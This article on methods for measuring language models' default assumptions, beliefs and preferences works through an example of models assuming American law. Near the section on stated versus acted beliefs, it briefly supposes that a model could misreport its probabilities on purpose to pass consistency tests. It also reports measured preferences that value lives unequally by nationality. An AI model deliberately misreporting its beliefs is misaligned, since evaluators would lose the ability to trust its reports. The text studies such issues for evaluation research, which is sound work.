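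Adding prompts, judges or models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting strategy accounted for only 15% of the measured error. Much of the rest was common to all the models, and combining their ratings worsened the match with pupils' learning.

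## Controls and criteria for calling a pattern systematic

Suppose a model describes American rules in 70% of its answers to prompts that name no country, with a narrow confidence interval. The model may be assuming that its users live in the United States. Alternatively, it may know little about other countries' rules, the prompts may contain American cues, or the analyst may have picked out one coincidence among many. Controls are extra test conditions that help distinguish these explanations. Criteria, set before the results come in, define how strong and widespread a pattern must be to count as systematic.

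### What each control tests

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that fits an assumption of American law |
|---|---|---|
| State that the user lives in the United States | The coding misses American answers | American rules nearly always |
| State that the user lives in Canada | The model gives American rules whatever the user says | American rules nearly vanish |
| Add a neutral sentence of equal length | Any extra text changes the answer | The rate hardly moves |
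| Calculate a chance baseline | A model with no preference would give the same rate | The rate is well above the baseline |
| Ask people which country the prompt is about | The wording gives the country away | Readers in different countries disagree or can't tell |
| Run other models | The pattern is peculiar to one model | Either result; it shows how far the pattern extends |
| Run the base model | Post-training created the pattern | Either result; it helps locate the source |

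The Canadian version is a negative control, a condition in which the pattern should be absent if the explanation is right. Suppose American rules appear in 97% of answers when the user claims to live in the United States, 70% when the user gives no location and 4% when the user claims to live in Canada. In that case, the model can answer for either country, and it usually answers for the United States when the user doesn't name one. If the Canadian figure were 60%, the model would be failing to use the stated location or would lack the Canadian rules, and the 70% would be weak evidence of where it assumes users live.

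Adding "I live in Canada" also makes the prompt longer and more personal, so the comparison needs a neutral sentence that contains no cultural hints. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that stated a cultural context with questions in the local language that didn't. Models did better with the context stated, but adding a single random word related to the culture before the local-language question sharply reduced the gap.

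The control should also be in the same language as the prompts. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight models' explicit answers about gender with what they implied when generating media. The implied answers were 0.72 points more male on the paper's scale (95% interval 0.34 to 1.10). English prompts that named a country understated this shift compared with prompts in that country's own language.

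### Adding neutral premises

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, built a measure called cross-contextual consistency on the neutral-text control. They put a sentence in front of each question that was on the same topic but carried no information about the answer. A sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, began with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They drew 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added premises, and calculated

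C3 = 1 − D,

where D is the distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A high C3 means that the premises hardly changed the answers.

To check whether the premises were neutral, Wu and colleagues counted models' correct answers on a statistics test with and without them. The differences centred near zero for all 26 models. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove each premise is neutral. The check also can't detect a premise that moves a model from one wrong answer to another.

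Prompts that leave out the country have no single correct answer, so a study of assumptions needs a different check. The premise "Many people visited the state employment office" is on topic and doesn't give away an exam answer, but it hints at the United States. The analyst could show readers the premises alone and ask which country they suggest.

Answers with a high C3 were more likely to be correct. On arithmetic problems, C3 ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for simple agreement between repeated samples. On the statistics test, the figures were only 59.7% and 57.7%. Models also got some questions wrong consistently, with or without premises. A stable answer is therefore good evidence of a regular habit, but it doesn't reliably show that the answer suits the user.

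Small samples can make a neutral premise look influential. If a prompt has a true rate of 50% in both conditions, 30 draws from each will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. Averaging the differences over 60 such prompts reduces the typical difference to 1.7 points, so the analyst should judge the control by the average.

### Chance baselines

A model with no preference between two options picks each one half the time. An open question about public rules has no fixed list of answers, and countries often share a rule, so an answer can match the American one by coincidence.

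Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, allowed for such coincidences. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the legal drinking age, and had annotators translate them into 12 languages and answer them for 49 places. A reply of "21" in Indonesian matches the American drinking age, but it is also correct for Indonesia. Their measure of bias is

B_US = P_obs − P_exp,

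where P_obs is the share of responses containing the American answer. P_exp is the share expected by coincidence, calculated for each question as the proportion of places using that language whose correct answer equals the American one.

Across 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in an average of 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected from coincidence. The excess averaged 24 points and ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

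The correction is probably too small for responses that list several countries. A response counts if the American answer appears anywhere in it, but the baseline assumes only one answer. If a response gave two answers, each with an independent 26% chance of matching, at least one would match 45% of the time (1 − 0.74²). This affects the largest category, the 17.5% of responses that gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, which is much clearer evidence of a default.

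### Human readers and other models

Asking people which country each prompt is about works best when the readers live in several countries and can answer "can't tell". If British, Indian and American readers all name the United States, the wording contains a cue, and the model may have read it correctly. If readers each name their own country, they are guessing from their own circumstances. An all-American panel would name the United States in both cases.

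Finding the pattern in other models doesn't weaken the claim about the model under study, but it adds little support, because the models may all be responding to the same feature of the prompt, as with the shared puzzle defaults. The controls on wording can test whether they are.

Comparing a tuned model with its base version helps show when the pattern arose. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a significantly larger excess of American answers in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which suggests that the later training strengthened the default. But if tuned models write longer answers that mention more countries, that could explain part of the increase without a stronger preference for the United States. Comparing answers that name the same number of countries would help test this.

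### The search problem

An analyst who reads thousands of answers looking for anything striking is testing many hypotheses, even without calculating p-values. If none of 100 candidate patterns is real, testing each at the 5% level will produce five false findings on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often searches of this kind go wrong. It distinguishes examples of a behaviour from patterns, which must predict outputs for new inputs. In the experiments, language models searched for patterns in other models' outputs, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The search methods ranged from asking the target model about itself to having an agent keep a research log, and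 none included a statistical test.

No list of true patterns existed, so the researchers retested each claimed pattern with 100 new queries and used the resulting p-values to estimate how many claims were false. The false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false, ranged from about 40% to nearly 100% across the methods.

The remedy is to keep the search apart from the test:

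1. Look for candidate patterns on one set of prompts.
2. Write down each hypothesis, the prompt population it covers, the coding rules and the minimum rate that would count.
3. Draw answers to new prompts from that population, and have coders who don't know the hypothesis label them.
4. Correct for every hypothesis tested on the new prompts, including those that failed.

Step 3 requires new prompts, because new samples from the old prompts would still reflect any peculiarities of those prompts. The correction in step 4 doesn't have to cover hypotheses that the analyst dropped during the search, since they were never tested on the new prompts.

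#### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. It limits the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m,

and accepts the first k hypotheses. Suppose ten candidates give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five above 0.2. With α = 0.05, Bonferroni requires 0.005 and accepts two. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, because 0.019 is below 4 × 0.05/10 = 0.020 while 0.030 is above 0.025.

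The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. Hypotheses about one model's answers can be related in many ways, so Madras and colleagues used a version that works under any dependence. They spent half of each method's queries on the search and half on testing. False discoveries fell to around the 10% target on average, though some tasks stayed above it, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. The methods also found 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries. Their algorithm, DISCO, recovers some of those patterns by adjusting the correction to the number of hypotheses it actually tests.

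#### What a confirmed hypothesis means

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, applied a similar procedure to models before and after a modification. They split the data by prompt, so no prompt contributed to both finding hypotheses and testing them. A judge model then used each hypothesis to guess which version had written an answer, and the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%.

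One of the modified models had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, while an average of 10 out of 50 passed on prompts asking the models to complete factual sentences. The procedure therefore produced no false positives on the personality and values prompts, where there was little difference to find, but this result doesn't extend to the factual prompts.

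In another experiment, Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt a known persona and checked whether the procedure could identify it. Almost every hypothesis (98.8%) passed the test on new prompts, but only about 65% described the persona. The others mostly described related, less specific traits. Passing shows that a hypothesis has some predictive power, but different hypotheses can predict the same answers. For example, "the model assumes American users" and "the model prefers the best-documented country" could both pass on English prompts about tax.

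### A noise-to-signal criterion

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, propose a numerical threshold for deciding whether a model's survey answers are stable enough to interpret. They gave twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, which researchers use to place countries on a two-dimensional cultural map. For model m and question q, the noise-to-signal ratio is

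NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

σ_seed is the standard deviation of ten answers to one fixed prompt, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers, and a ratio above 1 fails the test.

After refusals were excluded, 117 pairs of model and question were usable, and 49 of them (42%) failed. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the gaps between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Still, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries tend to be. The results therefore support a general lean towards that half much better than any claim that a model resembles a particular country.

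#### Problems with the criterion

The denominator measures how much models differ, so a pattern that the models share can have a high ratio and fail. Suppose twelve models assume American law in 88% to 92% of answers, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between models, and rewording moves each model's rate by 5 points. Even with no sampling noise, the ratio is 3.3. Every model fails, although each has a strong and fairly steady American default. The language effect that Wang and Suresh found in all their models could fail for the same reason.

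A large denominator can also hide instability. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt differently from the reference version. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models differed so much on that question.

Adding the two standard deviations overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. The usual formula in that case is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs above 1 when applied to the published values. Because the sum is an upper limit on the noise, it makes a model easier to fail, so Nguyen and Ahmad's description of it as conservative is correct only for the pairs that pass.

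Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a σ_seed of zero on every question because the researchers ran it deterministically. They explain that its API has no seed setting, and they treat its ratios as lower bounds. But repeated requests at a higher temperature would have produced varying answers even without a seed setting. Without those samples, the model's stability can't be judged from the zero.

The ratio is suited to testing whether one answer can tell models apart. Nguyen and Ahmad call it a check on reliability, not validity. To decide whether a single model makes an assumption, the analyst should compare θ with a baseline or minimum rate fixed in advance, and use the other models to see how common the assumption is.

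### What to report

Four results would let readers judge a claim that a model systematically makes an assumption:

- θ, with an interval that treats the prompts as a sample
- the distribution of p(x) across prompts
- the rate in the weakest topic group
- the minimum rate that the analyst set before seeing the results

A minimum rate is necessary because a large enough study can find a statistically significant difference between a rate of 17% and a chance baseline of 15%, and few people would call that a systematic assumption. The right minimum depends on the claim. Half of all answers is a natural choice for "usually assumes", while a warning to users about serious harm might need only 5%. Analysts need to set the minimum before they see the results, because choosing a threshold of 60% after seeing a rate of 63% does not test the claim.

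The distribution shows any split between prompts that the average hides. The weakest group shows where the claim is most likely to fail, but its estimated rate is usually too low. If six groups have the same true rate and each estimate has a standard error of 8 points, the lowest estimate will be about 10 points too low on average. The interval for the weakest group should account for the analyst having picked it because its estimate was lowest.

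#### When there are no exceptions

An analyst may find that all 60 prompts in a study produce the assumption and conclude that the model always makes it. If a proportion ε of the population are exceptions, the chance that 60 independently sampled prompts include none is (1 − ε)⁶⁰. The largest ε that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − ε)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

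If a pattern holds in all 60 sampled prompts, the analyst can say with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 5% of the population of prompts. When a sample has no exceptions, this limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. One exception among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

The calculation depends on independent sampling. If the 60 prompts were five rewordings each of 12 questions, and rewordings always gave the same result, the study would contain 12 independent cases and the limit would be 22%.

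### An invented data set

An analyst reads some pilot answers and picks four candidate patterns to test on new prompts. One is that the model assumes American law applies when an English prompt names no country. The population is questions from the public on six topics, weighted equally. The analyst samples ten prompts per topic and draws ten answers to each at temperature 1, for 600 answers in all.

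The analyst decides in advance to call the pattern systematic only if the whole interval for θ lies above 50% and no topic has an interval entirely below 50%. The table shows the percentage of answers that take American law for granted.

| Topic | Average | Lowest prompt | Highest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| Unemployment benefits | 85 | 70 | 100 |
| Employment rights | 80 | 60 | 100 |
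| Renting a home | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Driving rules | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Data privacy | 20 | 0 | 50 |

The estimate of θ is 70%. Because the six topics make up the whole population, only the variation between prompts within each topic adds error, and the standard error is 1.9 points. The 95% interval is 66% to 74%, or 65% to 75% after a Bonferroni correction for the four patterns tested. The first criterion is met. (If the six topics were a sample from all areas of law, the uncorrected interval would be 43% to 97%, and it would not be.)

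The controls mostly support the claim. American rules appear in 97% of answers when the user says they live in the United States and in 4% when the user says they live in Canada. Adding a neutral sentence lowers the rate to 68%, with an interval for the change from a 6.5-point fall to a 2.5-point rise. A model choosing at random among eight English-speaking countries would give American rules in about 15% of answers, allowing for rules that countries share. Two other models give them in 64% and 73% of answers, so the pattern isn't unique to this model.

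Most human readers outside the United States identify two of the driving prompts as American because they spell the noun "license". The model gave American rules in 100% and 90% of its answers to these prompts. Removing both prompts lowers the driving rate to 64% and θ to 69%, which doesn't change the result on either criterion.

Data privacy fails the second criterion. Its 95% interval is 8% to 32%, or 2% to 38% when widened to account for picking the lowest of six topics. The distribution of p(x) also supports this, since nine of the ten prompts with rates below 50% concern data privacy.

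This model usually assumes that American law applies, but it does not do so systematically across the population the analyst defined. The other five topics average 80%, but a claim limited to them would be a new hypothesis and would need its own set of new prompts, because the analyst chose that boundary after seeing the answers.

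## Testing whether the assumption predicts other behaviour

A strong way to test an assumption inferred from some of a model's answers is to use it to predict answers of a different kind. For example, a model that usually describes American law when nobody names a country may be assuming that the user is in the United States, in which case it should also tend to give 911 as the emergency number. This is a stronger test than asking more legal questions, which can confirm the first habit but can't show whether anything connects it to the second.

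### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ran such a test on judgements about facts that are either true or false. They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- patients from a US health survey, who may have chronic kidney disease
- transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf
- pairs of conditions from social-science experiments, where the model judges which condition produced the higher average result

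The model answered 16 prompts about each case at temperature 1. In three, it estimated how likely the fact was, once as a number, once on a five-point scale and once by choosing a range. In another, it made a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also required decisions, but four set a probability threshold for acting, four specified the relative severity of the two possible errors, and four offered a bet.

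The conditions came in matching sets. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless screening, someone who wants the best average result should screen a patient whose risk is above 10%. The same person should also accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, as long as the risk is above 10%.

The statistical model gives each case i one hidden number z_i between 0 and 1, which plays the part of a degree of belief. For decision j,

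log[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α_j + β_j · log[z_i / (1 − z_i)],

where β_j is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the answers vary around z itself, which fixes the scale. Given z, the model treats the 16 answers as independent, so z has to account for all the correlation between them.

The probability of a "yes" is 50% where the log-odds of z equal −α_j/β_j. With α = 3.3 and β = 1.5, this point is z = 0.10, and the language model answers yes 25% of the time at z = 0.05 and 77% of the time at z = 0.20. With α = 11 and β = 5, the 50% point is the same, but the model answers yes 2% of the time at z = 0.05 and 98% of the time at z = 0.20. More capable language models came closer to this sharp switch.

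Smolin and Wilder estimated the α's and β's on about 80% of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. In one version they predicted the 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and in the other they did the reverse.

Success was measured by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and explained 60–90% of the variance in those models' answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or replacing the straight-line formula with a flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the single numerical probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

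The scores of some weaker models describe only part of their behaviour, because Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if software could read all 16 answers. Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases this way, while the two GPT-5.6 models lost almost none.

#### New framings and new domains

A formula fitted separately to each decision can absorb quirks of that decision. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted one shared formula to every decision with an explicit or implied threshold τ:

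log[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α + β · (log[z / (1 − z)] − log[τ / (1 − τ)]).

They fitted the formula to two of the three framings (thresholds, error costs and bets) and predicted the third. They then did the same across the three domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all the decisions in the right order and explained roughly 60–80% of the variance. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models. The formula also transferred less well when it was fitted to the other two domains and used to predict Werewolf decisions from the likelihood answers.

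Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. A model that gives something a 60% probability but turns down a favourable bet on it may therefore have a consistent z behind both answers, with a higher threshold for betting.

#### From kidney disease to a user's country

All 16 prompts about a patient contained the same profile, which gave details such as age and diabetes status. If age affects the screening decision and the bet separately, the two will be correlated even without a shared internal state, and z will summarize the risk visible in the profile. Smolin and Wilder claim only that z is useful for prediction. Predicting the decisions directly from the patients' details would show how much z adds.

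The prompts also asked openly about the fact in question, whereas nobody mentions a background assumption. If the model assumes an American user equally strongly in every conversation, z never varies, so it can't correlate with anything. An analyst would have to add cues of varying strength, such as British spelling or a price in pounds, and measure answers about benefits, emergency numbers and dates in separate conversations.

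If one hidden number explains the answers, the effects of these cues must be proportional. A cue that changes the log-odds of z by Δ changes those of answer j by β_jΔ, so the ratio between the changes in any two answers is the same for every cue. Suppose British spelling lowers the log-odds of American benefits by 1 and those of 911 by 2. If a price in pounds lowers the first by 1.5, it should lower the second by 3. If the second barely changes, one number can't explain both habits. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest this test is feasible, but they concern judgements about a named binary fact, so they give little indication of how it would come out.

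### Whether models act on the beliefs they state

Asking a model for a probability takes much less computation than inferring one from 15 other answers, but the model may not act on the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. (Wilder is an author of this paper too.) They ran GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout five times on each of 200 cases per task. The model gave the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

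Yamin and colleagues derived two conditions that should hold if a model's stated probability guides its decision. The conditions apply whatever the model's preferences are, and they allow for some randomness in its choices.

The stated probability should contain all the information about the patient's true condition that the model uses in deciding. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a stated probability of 30% but diagnoses only some of them. If the diagnosed patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. In symbols, the action a and the true state θ should be independent given the stated probability p.

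A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass that test, so a second condition is needed. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of independence. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the patient's true condition from the stated probability, with and without the model's action. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the other models. The 95% interval for the reduction was entirely above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

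They describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair on average but not for heart disease, where the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1. The results supported the second condition better. Choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, shifted in the wrong direction in one (Llama on fever), and were compatible with no shift in the other six.

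The stated probabilities also broke the rules of probability. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks in each possible subgroup, weighted by the patient's chance of being in that subgroup. The models usually departed from this rule more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this test.

A model that passes both decision tests acts like some nearly rational decision-maker who believes the stated probability. But Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose.

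The same approach could supplement the experiments in which models stated their assumptions about users. An analyst who knows where users live could group users for whom the model states the same probability of being American. If, within a group, the users who receive American rules are more often American than the others, the model is using cues that its stated probability doesn't reflect.

### The dispute over stable preferences

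Researchers have used a similar strategy to argue that models have values of their own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and modelled the choices as

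Pr(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If these utilities predict choices that were not used to fit them, then a single ranking with some noise describes the model's preferences well.

The predictions became more accurate as models grew more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes.

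In one experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, fitted utilities predicted answers of a different kind. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they scale up.

Their most striking results are exchange rates, the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. To calculate them, they fitted the curve U(N) = a · ln N + b for each good, where N is the quantity. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small errors, because an error of δ in b multiplies the rate by e^(δ/a). With a = 0.5, an error of 0.5 in b changes the rate by a factor of 2.7. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a "No preference"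 option, its ranking of nationalities disappeared.

#### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the wording, language and option labels. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task the model was doing when it made the choice. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or had no writing task. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before picking an option. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices.

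In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair of writing contexts. The choices differed significantly in 111 of 300 comparisons (37%), where chance alone would give about 15. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with other changes:

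| What changed | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Chance could easily explain the results for paraphrase and temperature. A study that only reworded its prompts would therefore have reported stable preferences.

The bare question also skewed the rankings, so it was not a neutral baseline. Each of the five models ranked richer countries (the "Global North") higher than its own average across contexts when it had no writing task, and ranked the Global South higher than average in vlog scripts.

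The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts (average rank correlation 0.96), but 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two of them. World events such as nuclear war moved least, and outcomes about animals and human lives moved most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other contexts.

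Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes shifted between contexts. They divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest.

Noise could account for part of that figure, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. If the true ratio never changed but each estimate had a typical error of 20%, the largest would still be about 1.6 times the smallest. The ratio also becomes unstable when the second utility is close to zero. And a ratio of utilities equals the number of lives a model would trade for another life only if utility grows in proportion to the number of lives, which the logarithmic curves of Mazeika and colleagues rule out. The 2.47 is good evidence that the utilities depend on context, but it doesn't measure the change in the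 ten-to-one figure.

The experiments don't show why the choices changed. A model writing a school essay may be predicting what such an essay would say. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences shift or only its inference about what the user expects.

#### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, started from the principle that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. The versions varied in quality (a poor generator or an excellent one) but not in amount (one generator or five).

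Sixteen model configurations compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each at temperature zero. When they compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, but they were less consistent when comparing versions with the fixed statements. The share of wins rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of the sequences, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% across configurations.

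Ajayi and colleagues argue that a coherent model would score close to 100%, and that even the most capable models are therefore significantly incoherent. The 59.5% is less bad than it sounds, though, because a single reversal in a sequence's six steps is enough to fail it. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a reversal, 61% of sequences would pass.

Models that ignore the improvements can also score well on this measure. A model that always chose the outside statement would produce only flat sequences and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and its average curve was notably flat. With reasoning on, it showed a significant trend across the seven versions in 58% of sequences. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed the strict test in only 25.3% of sequences but showed a trend in 86.1%. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, although human reviewers and GPT-5.5 then checked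 them.

An easier test used an outcome's position on its ladder to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions ranked a choice in favour of the ladder outcome above a choice against it 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the positions were shuffled. The held-out choices involved the same ladders and statements as the choices used for fitting, so the test doesn't show that the preferences carry over to a new kind of question.

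Larger models and reasoning did not always improve results. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the strict score by 17 to 33 points for the three GPT-5.4 models but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5.

#### Which claims survive

Neither reply overturns the broad ranking of outcomes. The models preferred saving lives to receiving money in every writing context, and their choices generally followed the improvements on the ladders. But the exact exchange rates aren't fixed properties of a model, because the utilities they are calculated from change with the task.

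The rarity of cycles is consistent with the frequent reversals on the ladders. Under the utility formula, with σ = 1 for both outcomes, a model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 98% of the time if the means differ by 3, but only 56% of the time if they differ by 0.2. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are mostly far apart, so cycles are rare, but neighbouring steps on a ladder can be close enough for reversals to be frequent.

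The claim that coherence grows with scale is now less certain. Ajayi and colleagues tested a different measure on a few model sizes. That isn't enough to overturn a trend across 23 models, but it shows that the trend may not extend to every kind of coherence. Neither reply repeated the experiments on gambles or open questions, so those results remain as Mazeika and colleagues reported them, for models from 2025 or earlier.

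### What it takes to have a belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder take this definition from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman but do not endorse it. On this view, strong transfer of Smolin and Wilder's predictions to new framings and domains counts as evidence that a model has beliefs, while a fall to chance accuracy would count against it.

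Whether an assumption predicts behaviour "well enough" depends on how it compares with rival explanations. If a model's answers default to American law, a rival explanation is that the model repeats whatever is most common in English text about each topic. Attributing a belief about the user's country is worthwhile if it predicts something the rival doesn't, such as that a new cue will shift several kinds of answer proportionally.

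In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two views of credences, or degrees of confidence in a proposition. Behaviourists treat a credence as a construct derived from consistent choices, while mentalists treat it as a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. The paper argues that scientists who attribute credences to language models usually mean them in the mentalist sense. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive.

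Keeling and Street also doubt that repeated answers would reveal a model's credences even if it had them. A user can change how often a model gives an answer by changing the temperature or truncating the less probable tokens, so that frequency can't be a simple reading of something stored in the model. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 conversations, researchers therefore can't simply infer that it is 95% confident. Keeling and Street accept that sampling at temperature 1 without truncation would avoid this distortion, but researchers would still lack a reason to think that a credence of 95% would produce that answer 95% of the time.

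Smolin and Wilder's results partly support this doubt. The strongest models came close to acting on a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, such a model would recommend screening in nearly every conversation whether z was 0.3 or 0.9. An analyst could then learn very little from the share of "yes" answers except that z was above the threshold. Answers to factual questions may behave differently, which the analyst could check by comparing their frequencies with a z inferred from other prompts.

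The doubt concerns confidence, so it leaves estimates of p(x) and θ untouched.

A mentalist would care most about evidence of internal causes. Researchers can train a probe to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street argue that this could work even if the model's internal states were not beliefs, for instance if they were desires that happened to correlate with the truth. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could alter an internal state and shift the model's answers, bets and stated probabilities together, in the proportions that a change of belief predicts.

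### Model, persona or conversation

Even a well-supported assumption may not belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder cite work by Chalmers, Beckmann and Butlin, and Goldstein and Lederman that distinguishes the trained model from a persona and from an instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. Different experiments help test whether the assumption belongs to each of these.

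| Candidate | What to vary | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Personas, system prompts and tasks | The assumption hardly changes |
| A persona | The persona, with the facts about the user fixed | The assumption differs between personas but is stable within each |
| One conversation | The reasoning or earlier messages | Answers agree within a conversation and differ between conversations that began with the same prompt |

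The shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found suggest that not every detailed preference belongs to the trained model. They don't show that the preferences belong to personas, because the prompts assigned a writing task, not a character. A cleaner test would give several personas the same range of tasks. For a study of American law, none of the personas should hint at a nationality.

Smolin and Wilder tested the third option on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason about the case five times without asking for a number, then sampled five separate probability answers after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. That share would have been close to zero if the trained model alone had determined the belief.

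In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected all 16 answers after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. Answers that followed different reasoning still usually predicted one another with some success. Smolin and Wilder take this as a sign that instances of one model tend to share beliefs, though the different pieces of reasoning also started from the same patient profile or game transcript.

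The same branching design could test a background assumption. Suppose a reasoning model describes American law in 70 of 100 conversations. The choice may have stayed open until the model wrote its answer, or the model may have assumed an American user early in 70 of them. An analyst could distinguish these cases by saving the reasoning from each conversation and sampling five answers after it. If nearly every set of five is all American or all generic, the choice is made during the reasoning, and the 70% is the share of conversations in which the reasoning leads to an American answer.
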